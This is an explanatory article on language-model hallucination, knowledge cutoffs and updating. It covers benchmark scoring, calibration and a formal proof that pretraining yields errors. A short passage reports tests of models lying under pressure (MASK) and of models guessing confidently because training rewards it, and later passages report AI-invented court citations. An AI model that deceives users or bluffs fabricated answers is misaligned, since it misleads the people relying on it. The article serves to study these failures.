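# Why language models hallucinate and why their knowledge is hard to update

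## What a language model knows and the two ways it fails

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, which have two long-standing weaknesses. First, they sometimes produce fluent, confident falsehoods, which researchers call hallucination. Second, their knowledge stops at a certain date, and developers have no cheap, reliable way to teach a released model new or changed facts. The two weaknesses are connected, because a model that lacks a fact may invent one, and some ways of teaching a model new facts make it invent more often.

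### Where a model's knowledge sits

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or fragments of words; Anthropic's *Models overview* equates 200,000 tokens with about 150,000 words. The model itself is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. From the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "The chief executive of Home Depot is", for instance, it might give "Ted" a probability of 0.9 and spread the rest over thousands of alternatives. The program picks a token, appends it and runs the network again. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

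$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The weights get their values in training. In the first stage, pretraining, the network predicts each token in a very large body of text from the ones before it, and an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. This lowers the average of $-\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$, which is zero when the network gives the actual next token a probability of 1 and grows without limit as that probability nears 0. To predict well, the network has to learn spelling, grammar and a great many facts. But nothing in the procedure checks whether a sentence is true. The text carries no "true/false" labels, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, and the network is trained only on examples of fluent language.

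Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training then uses examples and rewards to turn it into an assistant. Anthropic (2026), for example, says that Claude Sonnet 5.5 got its language abilities from pretraining on large datasets and then underwent "substantial post-training" to make it an effective assistant.

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone ("parameter" is another word for a weight). "Knowledge" is a loose term here, because the weights are numbers that together make some continuations more likely than others, not a list of sentences that somebody could look up and correct.

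The other source of facts is the prompt, the text that the model receives along with a question. It may include the earlier conversation, documents, search results and a system prompt, standing text that the developer places before the user's words. Anthropic's apps use their system prompts to supply the current date at the start of every conversation, according to Anthropic's *System Prompts*. A prompt can be very long. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation page for the company's most capable model, gives a limit of 1,050,000 tokens. But a prompt affects only the answers in its own conversation, because it doesn't change the model's weights.

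### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is either false or unsupported by the material the model was given. OpenAI's definition covers only false statements. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) also includes unsupported ones.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to machine translation, where it described output unrelated to the source text. Summarization researchers then used it for passages that the source did not support, and it later came to cover false claims about the world. The two standards, agreement with a source and truth about the world, can conflict. Suppose a model is given a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and is asked where he lives. If it replies that he is a fictional character with no real address,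 the reply is an error when judged against the passage, even though it is true.

A reader can find errors against a supplied document without outside knowledge. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an article reports that a company missed analysts' revenue expectations and that its chief executive blamed supply chains, but the model wrote in its summary that the company beat expectations and the chief executive praised its performance. Finding an error against the world requires an outside source. For example, if a model names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, somebody has to consult a source to find out that Jon Fosse won it.

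Liu and colleagues turn this into a general test. Before calling an answer a hallucination, an evaluator must specify a reference world $W$ (a document, a database, the real world), the part of it that was available to the model, and a policy $P$ for which source takes precedence when two disagree. A truth function $T_{W,P}(x,c)$ then labels each claim $c$ in the answer to an input $x$ as true, false or unknown, and an answer with at least one false claim is a hallucination. The test is narrower than the older usage in one respect. If a summary adds something that the document neither supports nor contradicts, the test labels the addition "unknown" and does not count it as a hallucination. Summarization research does count it, even when it is true.

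Many papers instead divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic, but they define these terms differently. In the older sense, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source document, and an extrinsic one adds something that can't be verified from it. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, redefines "extrinsic" as inconsistent with the model's training data. It keeps "intrinsic" for conflicts with the input, even when the input is false. If a document says the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars and a user asks where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is a hallucination. Two results tables may therefore use the same word for different errors. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) also criticizes this inconsistency, because the choice of definition directly affects what a benchmark measures.

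### Lies, reasoning slips and outdated answers

A lie contradicts what the speaker believes, while a hallucination only has to contradict the facts. Developers test for the two separately, and a model can improve on one while getting worse on the other. To see how often Claude Sonnet 5.5 made things up, Anthropic asked it factual questions on 41 subjects without letting it look anything up. A public test called MASK measured whether it would assert something it believed false when a user or its instructions pressed it to. Sonnet 5.5 did better than its predecessor on the factual questions, when its wrong answers were weighed against its right ones, but worse on MASK.

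Researchers disagree about an intermediate case, in which a model represents its own uncertainty internally but still answers confidently because training rewarded confident answers. Liu and colleagues call this an incentive error and exclude it from hallucination, which they reserve for a wrong internal picture of the world. OpenAI considers rewarded guessing a main reason that hallucinations persist. Readers cannot tell from an answer whether it came from an incentive error or a wrong internal picture, which favours defining hallucination by the output alone and using experiments to find the cause.

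In a reasoning slip, a model starts with correct information but combines it incorrectly. Alansari and Luqman classify this as a subtype of hallucination and give the example of a model that answers 50 when asked for 5 + 5 × 5, which is 30. Treating reasoning slips separately is more useful, because the error didn't come from a missing fact and a newer document wouldn't fix it.

Some of a model's wrong answers were once right. For example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 will name Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. Bang and colleagues don't count this as a hallucination, because the answer agrees with the training data. By Liu and colleagues' test, it is a hallucination if the answer is checked against the world today. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) offers better terms for the problem by treating a fact as a function of time,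 so that each holder of an office is the correct answer for one interval. Naming a past holder is stale recall, while naming someone who never held the office is confabulation. Both errors are equally unhelpful to a user asking about the present, but they differ in origin. In stale recall, the model accurately remembers information that has since become outdated, so only newer information will correct it. Confabulation can happen even when the training data contained the right answer.

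### Abstention and calibration

A model can also abstain, or decline to answer, for example by outputting "I don't know." A question with a single right answer can therefore lead to a correct answer, an error or an abstention. Whether a model abstains at the right moments depends on its calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 90 per cent sure of 50 of its answers, and 45 of those are right. It is 20 per cent sure of the other 50, and 10 of those are right. The model is perfectly calibrated, although it knows little more than half the answers. If it answers every question, it gets 55 right and 45 wrong. If it abstains whenever its confidence is below 50 per cent, it gets 45 right and 5 wrong, and leaves 50 unanswered. Abstaining avoids 40 errors but loses 10 correct answers. A second model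 that also gets 55 right but is 90 per cent sure of every answer cannot use its confidence to decide which questions to skip, because it is equally confident when it is right and when it is wrong.

OpenAI argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain when uncertain. Liu and colleagues agree that abstaining prevents false statements, but object that it does not supply the missing fact. Their example is a software agent that has to submit a web form but has no record of the button. A well-calibrated agent will report that it is unsure how to proceed, but it will still not submit the form.

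### The knowledge cutoff

The knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training data holds little or nothing. OpenAI gives April 30, 2026 for GPT-6 Astra. Such dates are approximate. Anthropic publishes two for each model, the end of the training data and an earlier "reliable knowledge cutoff". For one model, these are January 2026 and August 2025. One likely reason for the gap is that people keep writing about an event for months or years, so the training data contains less about the most recent events. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) found that in older models the effective cutoff differed from one part of the training data to another and was often far from the reported date. A model may also know of events up to a few months after its stated cutoff, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025).

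A model's weights normally stay fixed after release. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the company does not change the weights behind an existing model name and releases each new version under a new one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* reports the same practice for the vast majority of providers. One reason is that customers who build software on a model want its behavior to stay the same. According to *LLMLagBench* (2025), major updates are also rare because further training of a large model is often impractical and risks catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge or skills when a network trains on something new. The paper also warns that an outdated fact can easily go unnoticed when it enters an answer to a question about something else, as when a model bases health advice on medical knowledge that has recently gone out of date.

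### Ways to update a model, and what a good update must do

Developers and users have five main ways to get a new fact into a model's answers:

- Retraining: the developer trains a new model from the beginning on newer text.
- Continued pretraining: the developer runs further next-token training on an existing model with new text.
- Fine-tuning: the developer or a customer trains the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, often questions with their answers.
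- Knowledge editing: an engineer changes one chosen fact by a small, targeted change to the model, without general retraining.
- Retrieval: software fetches documents at the time of the question and places them in the prompt, and the model answers from them (retrieval-augmented generation).

Some customers can add text to a model's prompt but can't change its weights. For example, OpenAI offers web search for GPT-6 Astra but not fine-tuning.

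The criteria for a good update come mostly from research on knowledge editing, where a fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, and an edit replaces the object. The updated model must give the new answer (reliability), even when a user words the question differently (generalization). It must also apply the change to facts that follow from it (portability). In an example from the survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), a model that has learned of a new US president should also name the new president's party. Everything unrelated must stay the same (locality), and *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a check that general abilities such as reasoning survive. When a model is updated repeatedly, these criteria apply to every update. *Knowledge Updating?* (2025) therefore tests a model on all of its edits after the latest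 one, and an early edit that a later one has undone counts as a failure. Finally, an update must be inexpensive, because otherwise developers could just retrain the whole model, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Integrating Large Language Models with Knowledge-Based Methods* (2025) describes as the traditional remedy and as computationally intensive and costly.

### An example: a new chief executive

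In November 2026 the American home-improvement chain Home Depot appointed Richard McPhail chief executive, effective November 23 (Fortune, 2026). He succeeded Ted Decker, chief executive since 2022. According to Mint's *Who is Richard McPhail?*, Jordan Broggi took over McPhail's previous job as chief financial officer, and Ann-Marie Campbell became president and chief operating officer. Decker also gave up the presidency but stayed on as chair of the board. GPT-6 Astra's knowledge cutoff is almost seven months before these changes.

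If somebody asks this model in December 2026 who runs Home Depot, with web search switched off, it will most likely answer Ted Decker. Its confidence may well be high, even if it is well calibrated on facts up to April 2026, because years of news coverage support that name and nothing in the weights marks the fact as expired. If the system prompt contains the date, the model can answer that Decker held the post in April and that this may have changed since, or it can decline to answer. With search switched on, it can find a news report and name McPhail, if it follows the report over what it learned in training.

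A follow-up question about why the board chose McPhail is riskier because the weights hold no old answer for the model to give, so it may invent a reason. Bang and colleagues list questions that require up-to-date knowledge among the sources of hallucination.

The change of chief executive also bears on other answers, though not on every answer that involves Decker or Home Depot.

| Question | Answer as of April 2026 | Answer after November 23, 2026 | What it tests |
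|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Home Depot's chief executive? | Ted Decker | Richard McPhail | New answer |
| Who runs Home Depot? | Ted Decker | Richard McPhail | Rewording |
| Which company does Richard McPhail head? | None | Home Depot | Consequence, with the relation reversed |
| When did Home Depot's chief executive join the company? | The year Decker joined | 2005 | Consequence, in two steps |
| Who is Home Depot's chief financial officer? | Richard McPhail | Jordan Broggi | Linked change |
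| Who is Home Depot's president? | Ted Decker | Ann-Marie Campbell | Linked change |
| Who chairs Home Depot's board? | Ted Decker | Ted Decker | Unchanged fact |
| Who was Home Depot's chief executive in 2024? | Ted Decker | Ted Decker | Unchanged fact |

A model that has learned only that McPhail is chief executive could work out that he probably no longer runs the finance department, but it would need a second update or a document to learn Broggi's name. *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective* (2023) illustrates linked facts with a similar change at Twitter in 2021. Parag Agrawal moved up from chief technology officer when Jack Dorsey resigned, so he no longer held his old title. An update also can't simply replace Decker's name with McPhail's everywhere, because that would wrongly make McPhail president and chair of the board, as well as chief executive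 in 2024.

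## How often models give false or outdated answers

Published hallucination rates for a single model can differ by a factor of more than 25. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, has a rate of 88 per cent in one test and 3.3 per cent in another. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports the first figure, which comes from hard factual questions that the model had to answer from its weights alone. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports the second, which comes from simple summaries of documents given to the model. The first rate is also a share of only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, while the second is a share of all its summaries.

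### SimpleQA

The most direct way to measure false answers is to ask a model many short questions with known answers. OpenAI's SimpleQA, which Wei and colleagues introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), has 4,326 such questions, including who received the IEEE's Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Each question must have a single answer that does not change over time. One person wrote each question and its answer, a second answered it without seeing the first answer, and OpenAI kept only the questions on which the two agreed. A language model grades the replies by comparing each one with the stored answer and marking it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

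The results from 2024 show why it is useful to count declined questions separately. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, got 38 per cent of the questions right and 61 per cent wrong, and declined 1 per cent. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got fewer right, at 29 per cent, but also far fewer wrong, at 36 per cent, and declined the other 35 per cent.

Which of them did better depends on the cost of a wrong answer. OpenAI combined two shares, the correct answers among all questions ($a$) and the correct answers among attempted questions ($b$), into one F-score:

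$$F=\frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

By this measure, GPT-4o scores 38 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 35. If wrong answers are instead subtracted from right ones, GPT-4o scores 38 − 61 = −23 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 29 − 36 = −7, which puts Claude ahead.

Both models were wrong less often in ordinary use than on this benchmark. OpenAI accepted a question only if at least one of several attempts by its own models had failed, which filtered out the easy facts that people ask about most. Some of the benchmark's own answers were also wrong. In 2025 Google DeepMind released SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 questions from which its researchers had removed faulty answers and near-duplicates.

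### AA-Omniscience

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, released a broader test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics from six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science with engineering and mathematics. Artificial Analysis reports that an AI agent wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. Models answer without tools, so the test measures parametric knowledge.

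A grading model marks each reply correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Artificial Analysis then reports three figures. Let $C$, $I$, $P$ and $A$ be the numbers of correct, incorrect, partial and unattempted answers, and $n$ their total.

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{C}{n}\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{I}{I+P+A}\qquad \text{net score}=100\cdot\frac{C-I}{n}$$

The net score runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer cancels a right one, while an abstention leaves the score unchanged, which gives developers a reason to train their models to abstain. At first, most models would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question, which earns a zero. The Decoder reported in November 2025 that only four of 40 models scored above zero.

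### What an 88 per cent hallucination rate means

At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the best net score but one of the worst hallucination rates. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives it an accuracy of 54 per cent, a hallucination rate of 88 per cent and a net score of 13. Out of every 100 questions, the model answered 54 correctly. It gave wrong answers to 88 per cent of the other 46, or about 40.5 questions, and declined or only partly answered the remaining 5.5. The net score is correct answers minus wrong ones, or 54 − 40.5 = 13.5, which matches the published 13 apart from rounding.

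So Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered about 40 per cent of the questions falsely. The same article wrongly defines the model's 88 per cent rate as "incorrect answers divided by total answers". On that definition, the model would have answered 54 per cent of the questions correctly and 88 per cent incorrectly, which adds up to 142 per cent. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* correctly explains that the smaller model's rate of 91 per cent means it nearly always bluffs when it doesn't know something.

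The general relation is simple. If $a$ is the accuracy and $h$ the hallucination rate, both as fractions, then the share of all answers that are false is $h(1-a)$, and

$$\text{net score}=100\,\bigl[a-h(1-a)\bigr]$$

Any model that always gives a full answer has a hallucination rate of 100 per cent, even if it gets 99 questions in 100 right. The well-calibrated model in the previous section's example has a hallucination rate of 100 per cent and a net score of 10 if it answers every question. If it declines the 50 questions on which it has little confidence, the rate falls to 5/55, or 9 per cent, and the net score rises to 40, although its knowledge is unchanged.

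A very low rate is just as uninformative. On September 5, 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the test, 1 per cent. This model has only about a billion weights, tiny by current standards, and it almost certainly got that result by declining to answer nearly every question. GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score that day, 44, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67 per cent.

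Other comparisons also suggest that knowing more and guessing less are separate abilities. Jackson and colleagues found that xAI's Grok 4 and GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting both answered 39 per cent of the questions correctly. Of the questions they did not answer correctly, Grok 4 gave false answers to 64 per cent and GPT-5 to 81 per cent. These hallucination rates amount to about 39 and 49 false answers per 100 questions. Accuracy rose strongly with model size, according to The Decoder, but the hallucination rate did not.

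Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points below that of its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. In March 2026 Artificial Analysis put the accuracy of the two models at 55 and 56 per cent. These figures imply that false answers fell from about 39 to about 23 per 100 questions. Accuracy barely changed, so the improvement must have come from the newer model declining to answer more often when it didn't know.

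### Results in late 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published with the first version, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or had errors. Most models score lower on the new set because it is harder, and the company warns against comparing scores across versions.

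On November 1, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68 per cent. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 per cent, followed by Carbon at 11 per cent.

The formulas above give most of the values missing from the rankings. In the table, ≈ marks a value calculated from the published ones, so it may be slightly off because of rounding.

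| Model | Version | Correct (%) | False (%) | Declined or partial (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 54 | ≈40.5 | ≈5.5 | 88 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 43 | ≈33 | ≈24 | 58 | 10 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 39 | ≈39 | ≈22 | 64 | 1 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39 | ≈49.5 | ≈11.5 | 81 | ≈−10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | ≈58.5 | ≈4.5 | ≈37 | 11 | 54 |
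| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68 | ≈22 | ≈10 | ≈69 | 46 |

Fable 5.1 answers about ten more questions per hundred correctly than Carbon, but it also gives nearly five times as many false answers. Fable 5.1 is therefore the better choice for someone who will check every answer, and Carbon for someone who won't. Argon is even more cautious than Carbon. Its net score was not among the top three, so it can't have answered more than about 49 per cent of the questions correctly, and it must have declined or only partly answered at least about half of them.

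News reports have mixed these models up. Voss wrote on November 13 that Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent. Artificial Analysis' page gives Carbon 11 per cent and Argon 4 per cent, so the 4.2 per cent is most likely Argon's figure under the wrong name. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, which confuses the net score with the hallucination rate. Voss also writes that xAI's Grok 4.2 hallucinated on roughly 22 per cent of the questions in a comparison that used AA-Omniscience data. In April Artificial Analysis listed one version of Grok 4.20 with a hallucination rate of 22 per cent. If that is the source of the figure, the model answered a smaller share of all questions falsely, because the rate leaves out the questions it got right.

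Even the correct figures come from unusual conditions, because Artificial Analysis picks difficult questions and the models it tests can't look anything up. The test is useful for comparing how models behave near the limits of their knowledge, but it is a poor guide to how many false statements a user will see in a day.

### Developers' own figures

Developers run their own factual tests before a release, and each chooses its own questions and denominator. Anthropic's factual test of Claude Sonnet 5.5 resembles AA-Omniscience in setup and scoring. In November 2026, Google claimed in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* that the model had its "lowest fabrication rate yet" in internal testing on Antigravity, Google's software for programming with AI agents. The claim compares Neon only with earlier Google models, and outsiders can't repeat the test.

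OpenAI's April 2025 system card for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, a safety report released with them, includes results on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. The older model o1 got 47 per cent right and 16 per cent wrong, while o3 got 59 per cent right and 33 per cent wrong. o3 gave more right answers and more wrong ones because it declined far fewer questions. OpenAI reports the 16 and 33 per cent as hallucination rates, calculated as shares of all questions. Artificial Analysis divides wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, which would give rates of 30 and 80 per cent.

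In August 2025, OpenAI also tested GPT-5 and o3 on prompts typical of those people send to ChatGPT. The models could search the web, and another model checked the individual claims in their answers. The share of claims with errors was 65 per cent lower for GPT-5's reasoning version than for o3. This is a relative reduction, so it doesn't show how many errors an answer contains, and longer answers have more chances for error. HalluHard, a 2026 test with longer conversations, found that models still hallucinate when they can search the web.

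### Invented citations in court

Court filings provide a partial count of how often false answers end up in people's work, which tests cannot measure. Opposing lawyers and judges look up the cases a brief cites and can easily tell when one doesn't exist. By June 2026, a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases with citations invented by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier, according to Voss. In one of them, the court fined two attorneys more than $110,000 for briefs with 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations.

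Voss doesn't name the tracker, and the article makes an error about Carbon, so its exact count may be unreliable. A larger problem is that nobody knows how many filings lawyers wrote using AI, so the count can't be turned into a rate. The count could have risen because more lawyers used these tools or because courts checked more closely, even if the models invented fewer cases than before. It also includes only the invented cases that somebody noticed.

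Invented sources have appeared in other professions too. Voss also reports that in October 2025 the consultancy Deloitte Australia partly refunded a government client for a report that contained fabricated academic references and an invented quotation. The report was priced at about 440,000 Australian dollars.

### Tests of outdated knowledge

SimpleQA leaves out questions whose answers change, so a model with a perfect score could still name the wrong chief executive of Home Depot. *FreshLLMs* (Vu and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA, an early test of changing facts. Some of its 600 questions have answers that never change, some have answers that change over years or within a year, and some rest on a false assumption. The researchers have to keep updating the answer key as facts change. The models of 2023 did poorly on questions about fast-changing facts and those with false assumptions.

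Another way to measure staleness is to compare a model's stated knowledge cutoff with its effective one. In 2024, Cheng and colleagues did this by collecting successive versions of the same Wikipedia articles and calculating how well a model predicted the text of each version. A model predicts text better if it has trained on that text, so the version it predicts best indicates the date of its knowledge for that article. The method doesn't require test questions, but it requires access to the model's token probabilities.

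Several models of the time best predicted versions of Wikipedia articles that were much older than the models' stated cutoffs. Cheng and colleagues found two causes in the training data. New collections of web pages contain many old copies of Wikipedia articles, and the software that developers use to remove duplicates misses copies that differ slightly. Several old versions of an article can therefore outweigh one new version.

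*Set the Clock* (Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found the same problem in models' answers. The researchers collected about 20,000 questions whose answers change over time, with the correct answer for each year from 2000 to 2023. LLaMA 2, a Meta model with training data from as late as 2022, mostly gave answers that had been right around 2019. After the researchers trained it to answer from its most recent knowledge, its score on the answers for 2022 rose by up to 62 per cent. Much of the newer information was therefore already in the weights, but the model had been giving older answers instead. Both results come from older models, and neither shows how large the gap is in a model of 2026.

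In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025), Pletenev and colleagues tested whether 12 language models could tell which questions have answers that change over time. A small classifier that the researchers trained for this task did better than the language models. Such a judgment would help a model decide when to search the web or warn the user. However, it is easier for a model to recognize that companies change chief executives than to recognize that a particular chief executive has left.

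A rough calculation shows how far good judgment can take a model. Suppose that the holders of a certain kind of post stay for $T$ years on average and that the chance of a change is the same at any time. The probability that a name is still right $t$ years after the model's effective cutoff is then

$$p=e^{-t/T}$$

If chief executives stay for seven years on average, a model with a cutoff at the end of April 2026 should be about 91 per cent confident at the end of that December that the chief executive it learned about in training still has the job. If its effective cutoff is a year earlier than its stated one, it should be about 79 per cent confident. Both estimates require today's date, which the model can't get from its weights.

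## Why pretraining produces false statements

A model trained on web pages will learn some of their mistakes, but pretraining would lead to false statements even if every sentence in the data were true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Their argument, which first appeared in the 2025 paper from OpenAI, applies to base models, before any post-training. It compares producing true statements with recognizing them. If a model cannot tell true statements of some kind from false ones, it will also produce false ones.

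### Turning a text generator into a classifier

Let $\mathcal{X}$ be a finite set of plausible texts, such as all sentences that give some person's birthday. It consists of valid texts $\mathcal{V}$ and errors $\mathcal{E}$. A base model $\hat p$ gives each text a probability, and its error rate is the total probability of the errors:

$$\text{err}=\hat p(\mathcal{E})=\sum_{x\in\mathcal{E}}\hat p(x)$$

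The training texts come from a distribution $p$ that gives errors no probability at all.

A model never errs under these definitions if it always outputs "I don't know", only repeats sentences from its training data, or matches $p$ exactly. A proof that pretraining leads to errors therefore has to show why pretraining doesn't normally produce such a model.

The proof uses a yes/no test that OpenAI calls Is-It-Valid. Half of the test examples are valid texts that follow the distribution $p$, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. A classifier has to label each one "valid" or "error". Any language model can serve as the classifier, because it already assigns probabilities to texts. The rule is to label a text valid if $\hat p(x)>1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test examples that this classifier gets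 wrong, then

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}-\delta$$

The ratio $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. For example, each person has one correct birthday and 364 incorrect ones. The last term, $\delta$, measures calibration. It equals $|\hat p(\mathcal{A})-p(\mathcal{A})|$, where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of texts that the classifier labels valid.

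Suppose a model has to state the birthdays of 1,000 people it has never read about. There are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors, and the model can do no better than give each statement a probability of 1/365,000. This is just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the classifier labels every statement an error. It therefore mislabels the valid half of the test, which makes $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ one half. No statement is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. The bound gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, and the true rate is 364/365, both of which round to 99.73 per cent.

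The proof considers texts above and below the threshold separately. Each false text above it adds $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ to the misclassification rate, because half of the test consists of false texts, each equally likely. The model generates that text with probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the text adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate.

Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the valid texts it rejects. Twice their weight in the test equals the share of the training distribution that lies below the threshold. The probability that the model generates a text below the threshold differs from this share by $\delta$. Valid texts contribute at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ to that probability, since there are only $|\mathcal{V}|$ of them and none below the threshold has a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Everything else the model generates there is false.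 Adding the results for texts above and below the threshold gives the bound.

This proof does not depend on the design of the network or on predicting one token at a time. A second version covers questions and answers. Its ratio term is the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

### Why training keeps the calibration term small

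A large $\delta$ would make the bound useless, so the argument needs a reason to expect a small one. The reason is cross-entropy, the loss that pretraining minimizes, which is the average of $-\log\hat p(x)$ over the training texts. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture that Kalai gave at MIT, include a short derivation. Multiply the probability of every text in $\mathcal{A}$ by $1+\alpha$, then rescale all probabilities so that they again add up to 1. The loss becomes

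$$\ell(\alpha)=\mathcal{L}(\hat p)+\log\bigl(1+\alpha\,\hat p(\mathcal{A})\bigr)-p(\mathcal{A})\log(1+\alpha)$$

and its slope at $\alpha=0$ is $\hat p(\mathcal{A})-p(\mathcal{A})$, which is $\delta$ apart from the sign.

If a model gives the texts in $\mathcal{A}$ a total probability of 0.6 when they make up only 0.5 of the training distribution, the slope is 0.1. Making those texts slightly less probable would then lower the loss. Training has reached a minimum only when the gap is zero. This assumes that the network can make such an adjustment and that training comes close to a minimum. OpenAI supports the assumption with 2023 results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the base model was well calibrated but became less so after reinforcement learning.

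The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration by comparing the model's output with the training text, not by checking whether the model's confidence predicts which answers are right. An assistant that often outputs "I don't know" has a large $\delta$ if the phrase is rare in the training text, even if the assistant abstains on exactly the right questions. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a model that does not hallucinate to be poorly calibrated by this measure.

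Horokh and Rizzo check the bound against models that never err. Their memorizing model has seen every valid text. The table instead shows a more realistic memorizing model whose training examples cover half of the distribution, with "I don't know" assumed to make up 10 per cent of the training text.

| Base model | Error rate | Twice the misclassification rate | $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the training distribution exactly | 0 | No more than the ratio term | 0 |
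| Always outputs "I don't know" | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only repeats its training examples | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Guesses every birthday uniformly | 0.997 | 1 | 0 |

The first model would need a prohibitively large amount of training data. The second and third avoid errors only by departing from the training distribution, which cross-entropy penalizes.

### Birthdays and other arbitrary facts

The bound matters most where true and false statements look alike. A model that has read enough words can recognize many misspellings it has never seen, because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays don't, so learning a thousand of them doesn't help it predict the next person's. Learning theorists describe this difference with the VC dimension, a measure of how many examples a learner may need in the worst case. For birthdays, it grows with the number of people.

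Kalai and Vempala had already proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) that a calibrated model hallucinates at a rate close to the share of facts that occur exactly once in its training data, provided that no single fact is too probable. Their theorem did not cover questions or abstentions, which the later work added.

The link comes from a method of Alan Turing's that I. J. Good published in 1953. It estimates how likely the next observation is to be something new. If we set aside one observation from a sample of $N$, it will be missing from the rest only if it occurred exactly once. The share of observations that occur once therefore estimates the total probability of everything the sample missed.

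A short calculation confirms this. If outcome $i$ has probability $q_i$, it is absent from all $N$ observations with probability $(1-q_i)^N$. The expected unseen probability $M$ and the expected share of single occurrences $G$ are

$$M=\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)^N\qquad G=\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)^{N-1}$$

and $G$ exceeds $M$ by at most $1/N$.

To apply the estimate to language models, Kalai and colleagues assume that every question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a set of possible answers, independently of all other questions. They also assume that each answer can be written in only one way and that each training example gives either the correct answer or "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered in exactly one training example, divided by the total number of training examples, $N$.

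The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, then uses a trick. Training data contain no information about the answers to unseen questions, so one may imagine that chance picks those answers only after training has finished. By then the model's probabilities, and so the classifier's labels, are fixed. On average, the classifier is no better than a coin toss on these questions. Twice its misclassification rate is therefore at least about the unseen share, which the singleton rate estimates. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

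$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\frac{2}{\min|\mathcal{E}|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

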